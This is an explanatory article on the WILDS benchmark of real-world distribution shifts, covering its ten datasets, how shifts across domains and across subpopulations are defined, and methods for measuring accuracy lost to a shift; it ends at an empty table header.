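# Real deployment shifts in the WILDS benchmark: how they were collected, measured and adapted to

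## What WILDS is and the terms needed to follow it

WILDS is a public collection of ten datasets for testing whether a machine-learning model still works when its data come from new places, times or people, for example from a camera in another stretch of forest or a hospital that supplied none of the training images. Researchers call such a collection a benchmark because it lets them compare methods on the same data with the same scoring. Pang Wei Koh and Shiori Sagawa of Stanford University led the project, with co-authors from Stanford, other universities, and organizations such as the French agricultural institute INRAE and the drug-discovery company Recursion. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) reported that, on every dataset, models with standard training did substantially worse when the data changed in this way than when they did not, and that existing methods for coping with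 such changes did not close the gap.

### Training data, test data and the assumption that links them

The models WILDS tests learn from examples, each of which pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as the species in it. The examples a model learns from are its training set. Researchers hold back other examples, the test set, and use them after training to estimate how well the model will do on new data.

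Training and test sets are usually made by collecting one dataset and splitting it at random. A blog post by the WILDS team for the Stanford AI Lab explains that this practice assumes training and test data are "independently and identically distributed" (i.i.d.). This means that every example is a separate draw from the same source, which a random split nearly guarantees.

Standard training leans on this assumption. It uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is on one example, and searches for the model *f* that makes the average loss over the *n* training examples as small as possible:

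(1/*n*) × [loss(*f*(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(*f*(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here x is an input and y is its label. The procedure is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). The "risk" is the expected loss on a new example, and the average loss over the training set is an estimate of it. With enough data and a model that has not simply memorized its examples, the estimate is good for new examples from the same source. Nothing in the formula ties the average to the model's loss on examples from other sources. The formula also does not account for where an example came from, so it does not distinguish a shortcut that happens to work in the training data from a sound rule.

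A difference between the data a model trained on and the data people test or use it on is a distribution shift. Robustness to distributional shift was one of the five research problems that Amodei, Olah and colleagues set out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). The damage can be large. In the slides for the 2021 conference talk on WILDS, David, Kundaje and colleagues, in *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts*, give the case of a species classifier that scored 47.0% on held-out photos from its training cameras and 31.0% on photos from cameras it had never encountered. (The score is macro F1, which counts rare species as heavily as common ones.)

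The higher figure is the in-distribution (ID) result, measured without the shift, and the lower one is the out-of-distribution (OOD) result, measured under it. Telling them apart requires knowing where each example came from, so WILDS records a domain alongside every input and label, such as a camera, hospital, country or user. The WILDS site defines a domain slightly more abstractly, as a distribution over data "that is similar in some way". The test domains may be new to the model, or they may be the training domains in different proportions, and some datasets combine both problems.

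The validation set is labelled data that researchers use to make decisions while developing a model, such as how fast it should learn and when to stop training. They cannot use the test set for these decisions, because the test score would then partly reflect choices made to suit that set. WILDS usually takes the validation data from domains that appear in neither the training set nor the test set, which makes it an OOD validation set. In the satellite dataset FMoW, for example, the training images date from before 2013, the validation images from 2013 to 2015 and the test images from 2016 onwards. All ten datasets except OGB-MolPCBA and CivilComments also come with at least one ID set for validation or testing.

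Every result also depends partly on chance. Training starts from random values and goes through the examples in random order, so two runs with identical settings produce somewhat different models. A replicate is a repeat of the training with a different random seed or a different division of the data (a "fold"). On Camelyon17, the WILDS dataset of tissue slides, test performance varies so much from seed to seed that the WILDS package page advises against using that dataset alone to try out new methods. An apparent improvement on those slides could easily be luck if each method was run only once.

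### What earlier tests left out

Researchers had plenty of tests for distribution shift before WILDS. David and colleagues sort them into synthetic perturbations and "disparate data splits".

Synthetic perturbations are changes that a program makes to existing images. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar damage to photographs from ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset. Colored MNIST tints handwritten digits so that colour predicts the digit during training but misleads the model at test time. Waterbirds, which Sagawa had helped to build, pastes pictures of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Disparate splits use unaltered images, but the training and test images differ greatly. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and a model trained on some of these styles has to recognize objects in another.

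Such tests are useful because the experimenter knows what has changed and, with a synthetic perturbation, can adjust the strength of the change and produce as much of it as the study needs. The Stanford AI Lab post calls them important testbeds for systematic study, but argues that robustness to one shift need not carry over to another. It cites Xie and colleagues (2021), in which a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset consistently harmed it on real satellite images. One case doesn't establish how often robustness fails to transfer, but it is enough reason not to rely on a model's score on tinted digits to predict how it will perform in a hospital.

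Realistic shifts are harder to analyse, however, because many things change at once. A new camera trap brings different light, colour, camera angle, background and vegetation, and a different mix of animals. When accuracy falls, nobody can tell from the drop alone which of these was responsible. WILDS gives up some experimental control in return for relevance, and is intended to complement the synthetic tests, not replace them.

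### Three criteria for choosing the datasets

The team worked with specialists who already used machine learning in their own fields and had encountered shifts there. A dataset had to meet three conditions.

One requirement was real-world relevance. The split between training and test sets and the measure of success had to match a situation in which somebody would use the model, and the team chose both with the specialists. For example, models trained on the code-completion dataset Py150 predict the next token (a word or symbol) in a program. Many tokens, such as brackets, are easy to predict. According to the WILDS announcement of the dataset, the score counts only the names of classes and methods, because programmers ask for those most often.

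The team also required that the shift cause a large drop in performance. It trained standard models with ERM and scored them on both the official OOD test set and held-out data without the shift. Several candidate datasets failed this requirement. In BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, David and colleagues found no substantial drop between day and night as long as the training set was diverse enough. In New York police records of street stops, where the task was to predict whether a person had a weapon, performance differed sharply between races, but the team traced the disparity to biased data and not to the shift. It is hard to establish that a shift causes a drop because the size of the gap depends on which ID comparison is used.

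Because WILDS only includes shifts that cause a large drop in performance, we cannot use it to estimate how often real shifts do harm. The driving data suggest that some real shifts are harmless.

The last condition was "potential leverage", which required the training data to cover several domains and every example to carry a domain label and other background information. Hospitals stain tissue differently, for example, and a model trained only on slides from one hospital has little to help it distinguish signs of a tumour from the effects of the local stain. If the training slides come from several hospitals, the stain varies while the signs of a tumour persist, and a training method can in principle use that difference. The datasets vary widely in how much leverage they offer. The training set has over 200 cameras in iWildCam2020, 5,008 reviewers in the Amazon dataset and more than 40,000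 groups of molecules in OGB-MolPCBA, whereas Camelyon17 has five hospitals in all, including those reserved for validation and testing. The leverage is only potential because the criterion does not guarantee that any known method can use the information.

WILDS omits some well-documented shifts because the team lacked suitable data. Speech recognition works less well for some demographic groups than for others, but the team had difficulty finding training recordings of natural speech from a diverse enough set of speakers. Medical records change over time and between hospitals, but clinical procedures and label definitions change too, which makes comparisons harder to interpret.

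### The ten datasets

| Dataset | Input | Prediction | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam2020 | Camera-trap photo | Animal species | Camera trap |
| Camelyon17 | Patch of a lymph-node tissue slide | Tumour or no tumour | Hospital |
| RxRx1 | Microscope image of cells | Genetic treatment the cells received | Experimental batch |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Graph of a molecule | Results of 128 biochemical tests | Molecular scaffold |
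| GlobalWheat | Overhead photo of a wheat field | Boxes around the wheat heads | Imaging session (place, time and sensor) |
| CivilComments | Online comment | Toxic or not toxic | Demographic identities the comment mentions |
| FMoW | Satellite image | Type of building or land use | Year and world region |
| PovertyMap | Satellite image | Index of household wealth | Country, and urban or rural area |
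| Amazon | Text of a product review | Star rating, 1 to 5 | Reviewer |
| Py150 | Source code up to some point | Next token | Code repository |

Nine of the ten WILDS datasets are modified versions of other groups' published datasets, and their full names end in "-wilds" to mark the difference. The tenth, OGB-MolPCBA, is unchanged. Scores on the original Camelyon17 or Amazon data therefore don't count as WILDS scores.

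Each domain in RxRx1 is one of 51 batches in which laboratory staff treated cells to suppress particular genes. They tried to hold temperature, humidity and the concentration of chemicals constant, but each batch still left traces in its images unrelated to the genes. Biologists call these batch effects, and a useful model has to be accurate despite them. Each domain in OGB-MolPCBA is a scaffold, a cluster of molecules with similar structure. Drug developers want predictions for molecules unlike the ones they have already measured, so the test scaffolds are absent from training. GlobalWheat covers fields in 12 countries, and its test images come from countries outside the training set, with other crop varieties and growing conditions.

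Unlike the other datasets, CivilComments defines a domain as a list of eight yes-or-no entries, one each for male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. The entries record whom a comment mentions, not who wrote it, so a comment can fall into several groups or none. A classifier may learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity and then flag harmless remarks about, for instance, Black people.

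### Releases and present state

The preprint appeared in December 2020, and version 1.0 of the software package, which Sagawa announced in *WILDS v1.0 Release* (2020), followed on 14 December with seven of the eventual ten datasets. Version 1.1 added Py150 and is dated 10 March 2021 on the *wilds* page of piwheels, an archive of Python software. This version also changed some existing datasets and default models to make training faster, so scores from the first version of the preprint are not always comparable with later ones.

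Version 1.2, released on 19 July 2021, added GlobalWheat and RxRx1, bringing WILDS to ten datasets (Sagawa, 2021, *WILDS v1.2 Release + ICML Announcement*). Three days later, the team presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In December 2021, Koh (2021) announced 14.5 million unlabelled examples for eight of the datasets, all but RxRx1 and Py150, in *WILDS v2.0 Release*. Sagawa and colleagues (2022) presented this extension in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The labelled data and the scoring did not change, so earlier results remain directly comparable, according to the WILDS front page.

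The WILDS package, which is still available, downloads the data, divides them into the official splits and computes the official scores. A single ERM run takes between 2 and 15 hours, depending on the dataset, on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor from 2017. The package's page lists version 2.0.1 without a release date, but the uploader used Python 3.14, which came out in October 2025, so the update is recent. The data have moved from CodaLab, a platform for reproducible experiments, to the hosting site Hugging Face, with the same contents, splits and evaluation rules. Older installations may still try to download from CodaLab, and only some releases have moved, which could make the earliest experiments awkward to repeat.

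The WILDS team opened its public leaderboards to outside submissions in 2021, and the first came from Yuge Shi and colleagues, with a training method called Fish. The package page now describes the leaderboard as "no longer actively maintained". Parts of the project's website are out of date: the *get started* page still refers to version 2.0.0 and CodaLab, and the dataset page still includes a promise of active maintenance. To find the best current result on a WILDS dataset, readers have to search individual papers and check which version of the data and which scoring rules the researchers used.

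## Deciding whether a shift is across domains or across subpopulations

Koh and colleagues describe every shift in WILDS with the same model of the data. Each domain d, such as a camera or a hospital, has its own distribution P_d, which determines how often each combination of input and label occurs there. A dataset is a mixture of these distributions. Domain d supplies a share q_train(d) of the training data and a share q_test(d) of the test data:

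P_train = Σ q_train(d) × P_d

P_test = Σ q_test(d) × P_d

The sums (Σ) run over all domains, and the shares in each line add up to 1. Both lines contain the same P_d, so only the shares can differ between training and test. A training domain is one whose q_train is above zero, and a test domain is one whose q_test is above zero. (The paper prints q_test in both definitions, an evident slip.)

In domain generalization, none of the test domains appear in the training data. Researchers usually measure the average error over the test data. To keep the problem tractable, the test domains are typically similar to the training ones, such as other hospitals or cameras.

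In a subpopulation shift, every test domain also appeared in training, but the domains' shares change. Researchers usually score the model on the domain where it does worst, because its loss there is the highest expected loss that any change of shares could produce. The expected loss on a mixture is the average of the losses on the separate domains, weighted by their shares, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when the worst domain gets all the weight. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) states the goal as finding the model that does best under the least favourable mixture or, equivalently, the one with the lowest loss on its worst group.

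### An invented example

Suppose a classifier's data come from two groups. Group A makes up 90% of the data, and the classifier is right on 95% of its examples. Group B makes up the other 10%, and the classifier is right on 60%. Average accuracy is

0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%

and worst-group accuracy is 60%. If the test data contain equal numbers from each group, accuracy falls to 77.5%, although the classifier has not changed. When B's share is t, accuracy is 95 − 35t, so it can never go below 60%. A developer can work all this out in advance from held-out examples with group labels. The figure for B is less certain, however. In a held-out set of 1,000 examples it rests on only 100, which gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point for A.

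Now suppose that 20% of the test examples come from group C, which was absent from training, and that A and B make up the rest in their old ratio. A and B contribute 0.8 × 91.5 = 73.2 points. C contributes between 0 and 20 points, so overall accuracy lies between 73.2% and 93.2%, and the results on A and B cannot narrow that range. The 60% floor doesn't apply to C either. To learn more, the developer needs labelled examples from C or from another group absent from training that resembles C. Domain generalization tests use held-out domains as stand-ins for those the model will be used on later, and the estimate is less reliable the less the two resemble each other.

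### Conflicting names

WILDS uses "domain shift" for any change in the shares of domains, which covers both settings. Many other writers use the term more narrowly. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) distinguishes "domain shifts", in which the test data contain unseen populations, from "subpopulation shifts", in which the groups stay the same but their proportions change, and treats both as domain generalization problems. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) likewise calls subpopulation shift a special case of domain generalization, in which the test domains are mixtures of the training distributions and the goal is worst-case rather than average performance.

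*Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks helps in Subpopulation Shift* (2021) uses "subpopulation shift" in almost the opposite sense. The classes stay the same, but the training and test subpopulations do not overlap. For example, a model might learn "dog" from terriers and then have to recognize poodles. WILDS would call this domain generalization. Checking whether the test groups appeared in training and whether the score is an average or a minimum is safer than relying on the term.

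### How to choose a setting

The same data can fit either setting. A developer could split one collection of product reviews so that the test reviewers are all new, which is a shift across domains, or so that they are the training reviewers in different proportions, which is a shift across subpopulations. Koh and colleagues choose the setting that they think best reflects the difficulty in the real application, and they describe some common considerations for making this choice.

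The choice depends largely on what the domains represent. If they are periods of time, domain generalization usually fits, because developers need to generalize from past data to future data. If they are demographic groups and the aim is to do better on minorities, subpopulation shift is usually more appropriate, because the training data contain these groups but have too few examples of some.

Collecting patient data from many hospitals or surveying households in another country is difficult, so developers often train on a few domains and use the model in others. In some applications, new domains keep appearing, as when customers sign up for a shop or ecologists install cameras, so no training set could cover them all. Both situations are reasons to treat the shift as domain generalization.

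It also matters whether the user will know the domain at test time. Someone with a satellite image presumably knows which continent it shows, and could use a model specialized for that continent if the training data covered it. A moderation system may have no record of which groups a comment mentions, so a single model has to serve all of them. For subpopulation shift, WILDS typically assumes the harder case, where the domain is unknown. In domain generalization, knowing the name of the new domain doesn't help by itself, because the training data has no examples from it.

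### Hybrid settings and very rare domains

Four of the ten WILDS datasets combine the two problems. The test domains are new, but a good average is not enough, because the score also depends on particular groups:

| Dataset | New at test time | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| FMoW | Later years | Accuracy in the worst of five world regions |
| PovertyMap | Countries | Correlation with measured wealth, in urban or rural areas, whichever is lower |
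| Amazon | Reviewers | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |
| Py150 | Code repositories | Accuracy on class and method names |

Testing the two shifts separately can miss a failure. In FMoW, the large performance gap between Africa and the other regions appears only when the model is also tested on later years. Combining shifts does not always widen performance gaps. In Amazon, Koh and colleagues found similar differences in performance between reviewers whether or not those reviewers were new. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) studies combined shifts in a more controlled way. For comparison, it samples images so that one attribute shifts while all the others stay uniformly distributed.

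Koh and colleagues also point out the awkward case of a test domain that appears in training, but only at a very low frequency. If 10 of 100,000 training photos come from a certain camera, its share is 0.0001, so by the definition this is subpopulation shift. In practice, the model can learn barely more about that camera than if it were absent. Ten held-out photos would also be too few for a useful estimate of accuracy, since the standard error would be around 15 percentage points.

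Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, handle this case more naturally. They describe data by attributes, such as the hospital or the colour of an object. "Low-data drift" means that some values of an attribute are much rarer in training than at test time. "Unseen data shift" is the special case where those values never appear in training, so a rare camera and an absent one differ only in how often they appear in the training data. For unseen data shift, the scheme also requires training data with several values of the attribute, so that a model has a chance to learn to ignore that attribute.

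*Contextures* (2025) distinguishes the two kinds of shift by their inputs instead of by domain names. A shift is a subpopulation shift if every input that can occur at test time could also have occurred in training, and domain generalization if some could not. Photos from a new camera would then be a subpopulation shift if the old cameras could have produced them all. *Contextures* argues that only subpopulation shift needs study for foundation models (large models that developers pretrain and then apply to other data), partly because developers commonly fine-tune such models on the new distribution anyway. That reason is less persuasive for a hospital that has no labelled slides of its own to fine-tune on.

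### CivilComments as the pure subpopulation case

CivilComments is the only dataset that WILDS treats purely as subpopulation shift. It contains 448,000 comments on online articles. At least ten crowdworkers reviewed each comment for toxicity, and a majority vote set the label. Crowdworkers also voted on which of the eight identities the comment mentions. The WILDS team split the articles at random, giving 269,038 comments for training, 45,180 for validation and 133,782 for testing. The groups have similar proportions in all three sets. The shift therefore comes entirely from the scoring, which measures how the model would perform if all the test comments came from its worst group.

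There are 16 groups, because each identity has one group of toxic comments and one of non-toxic comments. Of the test comments that mention "other religions", 2,980 are non-toxic and 520 are toxic, so a filter that never flagged anything would be right on 85% of them. Splitting the comments shows that its accuracy is 100% on the non-toxic group and 0% on the toxic group. Koh and colleagues also wanted to reveal cases where a model has the same overall accuracy on two identities but makes different errors, mostly flagging non-toxic comments about one and missing toxic comments about the other.

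A comment can fall into several groups or none, so the groups' shares need not add up to 1, and the dataset departs slightly from the mixture formula.

The team trained DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, with ERM. Over five runs, accuracy averaged 92.2% on all test comments and 56.0% (standard deviation 3.6 points) on the worst group, a gap of 36.2 points.

The scarcity of toxic comments explains much of the gap. The ERM models did worse on toxic comments than on harmless ones, and were right on only 57.4% of the toxic comments that mention other religions, for example. The bias that motivated the dataset, a false link between mentions of a group and toxicity, should instead make a model flag too many harmless comments. Sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally, without using the identities, raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2%. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning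 under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) similarly attributes the imbalance across the 16 groups largely to the scarcity of toxic examples.

The suspected bias is easier to see when training gives each label equal weight. One model trained this way correctly classified 92.6% of the harmless comments that mention Christians but only 72.2% of those that mention Black people. This gap could still partly reflect how difficult or ambiguous the comments are. Training on each group alone would help check this, but some groups are too small. Comments that mention Black people, for example, make up less than 4% of the training data.

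The gap persists in recent work with similar models. In *UNMASK* (2026), ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 59.0% with the language model BERT and 55.7% with its successor RoBERTa, while the best methods reached about 72%.

### What the two settings leave out

The formula holds each P_d fixed, so a domain's distribution cannot change. Changes in clinical procedures and label definitions in medical records do not fit this model, because they alter the relation between input and label, which researchers call concept drift. One could treat the hospital as a new domain after such a change, but the two-way scheme would not distinguish it from a hospital with unfamiliar scanners. The two cases may need very different remedies. A more robust model might cope with unfamiliar images, but if doctors have redefined the disease, the old labels are wrong for the new task.

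Some later methods separate these causes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a drop in performance into three parts. The first comes from moving from the training inputs to a set of inputs common to both distributions, and the second from moving from that common set to the test inputs. The third comes from a change in how labels relate to inputs, which is measured only on the common set because the two distributions can't be compared elsewhere. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) also separates changes in inputs from changes in outcomes, then looks for subgroups in which either change causes a large drop in performance. An expert sets the minimum subgroup size and the smallest drop worth reporting.

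How much the omission matters depends on the data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) reports that changes in the relation between input and label are common in tabular data, often because the table lacks variables that affect the outcome. WILDS has images, text, code and molecules but no tables, so its two settings may be a poorer guide to tabular data such as credit records. The survey also questions whether shifts defined by preset attributes or data sources, as in WILDS, simulate real situations well enough.

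WILDS also excludes feedback loops, in which the model changes the data it later receives. For example, a recommendation system influences what its users look at, and criminals adapt to a fraud detector. With such feedback, the test shares and even the P_d in the formula would depend on the model, so a fixed test set could not capture the shift.

### Later criticism

Yang and colleagues argue that "subpopulation shift" covers several problems that need different treatment. They distinguish four types and trained over 10,000 models, using 20 methods and 12 datasets. In one experiment they kept the features that a model had learned with ERM and retrained only its final classifier, giving groups or classes equal influence:

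| Type of shift | Problem in the training data | Relative improvement over ERM in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute goes together with a label, but not at test time | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attribute values are rare | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | Some labels are rare | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalization | Some attribute values are absent | −0.4 |

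WILDS calls the last type domain generalization. Yang and colleagues classify CivilComments as a mixture of attribute imbalance and class imbalance, which is consistent with the large gain from balancing its labels. Their results are a good reason to ask why a model performs poorly on a group before choosing a remedy.

Wiles and colleagues compared 19 methods and found that the best one varied between datasets even within the same type of shift, so finer categories do not make the choice of method automatic. They add that it is unclear how to identify the type of shift in a given application. The WILDS team also listed how to characterize and categorize these shifts as an open question at the end of the slides for its 2021 conference talk.

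Other criticism concerns the worst-group score. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. For a toxicity filter, precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, so a filter's official score can improve while a larger share of its flags are wrong.

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, find that the WILDS score on CivilComments mostly tracks how often a model answers "toxic". They prefer to average the accuracies on toxic and non-toxic comments within each identity, then take the minimum across identities. This prevents a model from raising its score by sacrificing accuracy on one label for the other, but it hides the imbalance that Koh and colleagues wanted to expose. An identity with 90% accuracy on toxic comments and 54% on non-toxic ones gets the same 72% as an identity with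 72% on both. Koh and colleagues had acknowledged a different weakness in their own score, which treats both kinds of error as equally serious when a real moderation service might not.

A minimum is also sensitive to noise. Marchenko and Somov tested 36 alternative prompts for Gemma 3 12B, a language model from Google, on CivilComments. The best prompt raised their version of the worst-group score by 1.9 points, but the highest-scoring of 36 equally good prompts would show a gain of 2.7 points on average by chance. A minimum can hide real progress too. In a test of toxicity detection in six languages, one prompt improved accuracy by 6.1 points on Amharic, which had been the worst language. Accuracy on German fell slightly, within the range of noise, making German the new worst language, so the minimum rose by only 2.4 points.

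## Measuring how much accuracy a shift costs

The difference between a model's score on held-out data from its training domains and its score on the test domains can be a misleading measure of a shift's effect on accuracy, because the two scores come from different data. The test domains may be harder, in which case a model would do worse on them even if it had trained only on them.

Write S(A→B) for the score of a model that trained on data from A and was then tried on data from B. The simple difference, S(train→train) − S(train→test), is the sum of two quantities:

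difficulty = S(train→train) − S(test→test)

cost of the shift = S(test→test) − S(train→test)

Koh and colleagues prefer to measure the accuracy drop caused by the shift where they can, because only this measure compares accuracies on the same data. If the test domains are easier than the training domains, the difficulty is negative, and the simple difference can hide a drop caused by the shift. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) similarly separates difficulty from the effect of the shift for log-loss, which penalizes a model for giving the right answer a low probability. When the inputs carry little information about the labels, this loss stays high even if the model trains perfectly on the test data.

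### Wheat in Europe and elsewhere

In GlobalWheat, a model's box around a wheat head (the spike that holds the grain) is correct if the area it shares with a true box is more than half of the area the two cover together. Accuracy on an image is the number of correct boxes divided by the total of correct boxes, missed heads and false boxes. The official score averages this accuracy over imaging sessions.

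The GlobalWheat-WILDS training set has 2,943 images from 18 sessions in Europe, and the test set has 1,434 images from 21 sessions in Australia and North America. An ERM model scored 77.1% on held-out European images and 51.2% on the test set. Some of that gap may reflect harder images, because wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others and closely packed heads are harder to tell apart.

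To control for this, the team moved half of each test session into the training set, removed the same number of European images, and scored models on the other half of each session. The model trained on the mixed set reached 63.3% and the one trained only on European images reached 49.6%, a gap of 13.7 points. The simple difference on the same images would be 27.5 points, about twice as large.

The other 13.8 points may not all come from the test images being harder. The mixed training set had only about 700 images from the test sessions, and the model also had to fit European wheat, so the shift could account for more than 13.7 points. Koh and colleagues infer from their mixed-to-test results that the OOD test sets are not intrinsically harder. The wheat scores support that only weakly, since the mixed model still falls well short of 77.1%.

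The cost also varies greatly between sessions:

| Session | Mixed training (%) | European training (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maricopa, US (first) | 48.9 | 17.9 | 31.0 |
| Maricopa, US (second) | 34.7 | 16.0 | 18.7 |
| Manhattan, Kansas (2017, early) | 73.6 | 52.7 | 20.9 |
| Saskatoon, Canada | 78.3 | 77.1 | 1.2 |

The second Maricopa session and the Kansas session have similar gaps, although their OOD scores are more than 36 points apart. The Maricopa photos have strong contrast and wheat heads hidden under leaves, so they are hard for both models. Some of the other figures are very uncertain. One Australian session contributed only eight images to this comparison, and most of its photos contain no wheat heads. An empty image scores either 0% or 100%, so the session's accuracy varied widely between replicates.

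### Five ways to set the baseline

Koh and colleagues describe five ways to obtain an ID score to compare with the official OOD score:

| Comparison | The ID model trains on | The ID score comes from | WILDS datasets that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Test domains | Test domains | None |
| Mixed-to-test | Training and test domains | Test domains | RxRx1, GlobalWheat, FMoW, PovertyMap |
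| Train-to-train | Training domains | Training domains | iWildCam2020, Camelyon17, Py150 |
| Average | Training domains | All groups together | CivilComments, Amazon |
| Random split | A random sample of all the data | Another random sample | OGB-MolPCBA |

**Test-to-test** directly measures the accuracy lost to the shift. A fair comparison needs as much labelled training data from the test domains as the official training set contains, and none of the ten datasets has that much. A smaller training set makes the ID score too low and the measured loss too small. The comparison is easier to run in a controlled experiment. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026), for example, trains models on images with altered class proportions or added noise, then scores all of them on the same 2,000 unaltered images.

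**Mixed-to-test** also keeps the test data fixed but needs fewer labels from the test domains. It tends to understate the accuracy drop because the model has to fit two kinds of data at once. It is still a useful check, because if no model can fit both, better training against the shift is unlikely to help. On RxRx1, the model trained on mixed data identified the genetic treatment in 39.8% of cell images, compared with 29.9% for the model trained on the official split.

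**Train-to-train** needs no extra training and no additional labels from the test domains, but it doesn't control for difficulty. This matters less when there are many domains and the test domains are chosen at random. Py150 has 2,471 test repositories, and the team drew both these and the repositories behind the ID test files at random. Accuracy on class and method names fell from 75.4% to 67.9%, and difficulty probably explains little of that drop. Camelyon17 has only one test hospital, so this argument doesn't apply there.

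The **average** comparison subtracts the model's score on the worst group (or, in Amazon, on the reviewer at the 10th percentile) from its overall score. It is practical when the groups are too small to train on separately. It can overstate the accuracy lost to the shift, because the worst group's examples may be harder and because the model will score badly on some small groups by chance.

A **random split** shuffles all the data and divides it again, keeping the training set the same size. It is simple, but the new test set contains a different mix of domains from the official one. If one test set is harder than the other, the measured gap can be too large or too small. WILDS used a random split for OGB-MolPCBA to match earlier work on that dataset. Average precision, a score that rewards ranking positive results above negative ones, was 34.4% on the random split and 27.2% on new scaffolds.

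In all five cases, the team reused settings it had chosen on the OOD validation set for the ID models. These models would have done slightly better with settings chosen for them, so this reuse makes the published gaps slightly too small.

### The datasets that did not qualify

A gap in performance between groups is not enough to establish that a shift is responsible, and the New York stop-and-frisk records are an example. The model used what an officer could observe before a stop to predict whether the pedestrian had a weapon. Koh and colleagues set the model's threshold so that it found 60% of all weapons in the test data, then measured precision, the share of flagged people who had a weapon. Precision was 13.5% for Black pedestrians, 18.3% for Hispanic pedestrians and 36.2% for White pedestrians.

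If too few training examples had caused the disparity, training on Black pedestrians alone should have helped, but with the same number of examples it gave a precision of 13.1%. Training only on stops in the Bronx, the borough with the lowest precision, changed precision there from 7.5% to 7.4%. Black and Hispanic people also made up more than 90% of the stops, so the data did not lack examples of them. The team suggests that the records are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. Training methods for distribution shift could not correct that noise.

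For BDD100K, models had to identify which of nine kinds of object, such as buses or traffic lights, appear in a driving scene. A model trained on a mixture of day and night images scored 87.1% on similar images and 89.7% on images taken outside daytime. A model trained on images from New York scored 87.9% there and 86.9% in California. These train-to-train comparisons don't rule out some harm from the shift, because night images could be easier for this task and so hide it. Earlier studies of the same collection found that models got worse at night at drawing boxes around objects or outlining them, whereas recognizing that a car is present may only require seeing its tail lights.

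ENCODE concerns proteins that attach to DNA and switch genes on or off. The model had to predict where a protein binds in a new type of cell, from the DNA sequence and a measurement of how accessible the DNA is in that cell. The team tested two proteins, MAX and JUND. It first used liver as the test tissue, then gave each cell type a turn:

| Protein and test cells | Train-to-train | Test-to-test | OOD |
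|---|---|---|---|
| MAX, liver | 68.3 | 57.6 | 45.0 |
| JUND, liver | 66.7 | 56.0 | 42.3 |
| MAX, each cell type in turn | 64.9 | 65.4 | 59.6 |
| JUND, each cell type in turn | 54.1 | 62.4 | 42.9 |

The scores are average precision, in per cent. For MAX in liver, the simple difference is 23.3 points, but a model trained on liver beat the OOD model by only 12.6. The liver data came from donor tissue and were noisier than data from laboratory cell lines. For JUND across all the cell types, the simple difference understates the loss, at 11.2 points against 19.5.

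On JUND, models trained on one cell type also did better than models trained on several, even without a shift, so either the model was too limited or its inputs lacked necessary information. Training was also unstable. With MAX, the runs that scored higher on the validation cells tended to score lower on liver, which would make it hard to choose a good model. The team left ENCODE out for these reasons, although most of its gaps were large.

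WILDS tested two shifts in Yelp reviews, one to later years and one to new users. Models trained on reviews from 2006 to 2013 were about 3 points less accurate in the worst later year than models trained on later reviews. For new users, accuracy averaged 71.5% and was 56.0% for the user at the 10th percentile. Much of that gap could be chance, because each user had only 25 test reviews. If every user were equally easy to predict, the 10th percentile would still be only 60.1%. The actual 10th percentile was also 56.0% for users in the training set, so being new made no difference to this score.

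### Why the benchmark cannot show how common drops are

WILDS contains only shifts with large drops. Counting the rejected datasets would not make the sample representative, because the team looked for candidates in fields where people already worried about shifts and turned some down for reasons other than a small drop. The size of the drop also depends on the task, as with the driving images, and on how the data is split. The team found only modest drops for many splits of Amazon reviews by year or product category.

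Other collections also have selection problems. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that the builders of NICO++, a later image benchmark, measured the shifts in earlier datasets and found only a narrow range. Estimating how often accuracy drops would require choosing the shifts before looking at the scores. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) comes closer to this with 7,650 shifts between places in three tabular datasets, which is three times the number of ordered pairs of 51 places. Such a design could estimate how common drops are in those data, but not in medical images or wildlife photos.

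### Splitting a drop into its causes

Even a good estimate of the total cost doesn't tell a developer what to fix. The three-part split by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* can help with that. Let R_train(x) be the model's expected loss on input x when the labels follow the training data, and R_test(x) the same when they follow the test data. With "shared inputs" standing for those common in both datasets, the parts are:

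- **Harder familiar inputs:** the average of R_train over the shared inputs, minus its average over the training inputs.
- **Changed labels:** the average of R_test − R_train over the shared inputs.
- **Unfamiliar inputs:** the average of R_test over the test inputs, minus its average over the shared inputs.

Adding the parts cancels the middle terms and leaves the total rise in loss. Nobody can collect the shared inputs directly, so the method trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. With equal numbers of each, it weights every training example by the estimated probability that it came from the test data, and every test example by the estimated probability that it came from the training data. It uses the weighted averages as estimates of the averages over the shared inputs.

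The results below come from predicting employment from census records and from classifying the satellite images in FMoW:

| Model and shift | Harder familiar inputs | Changed labels | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
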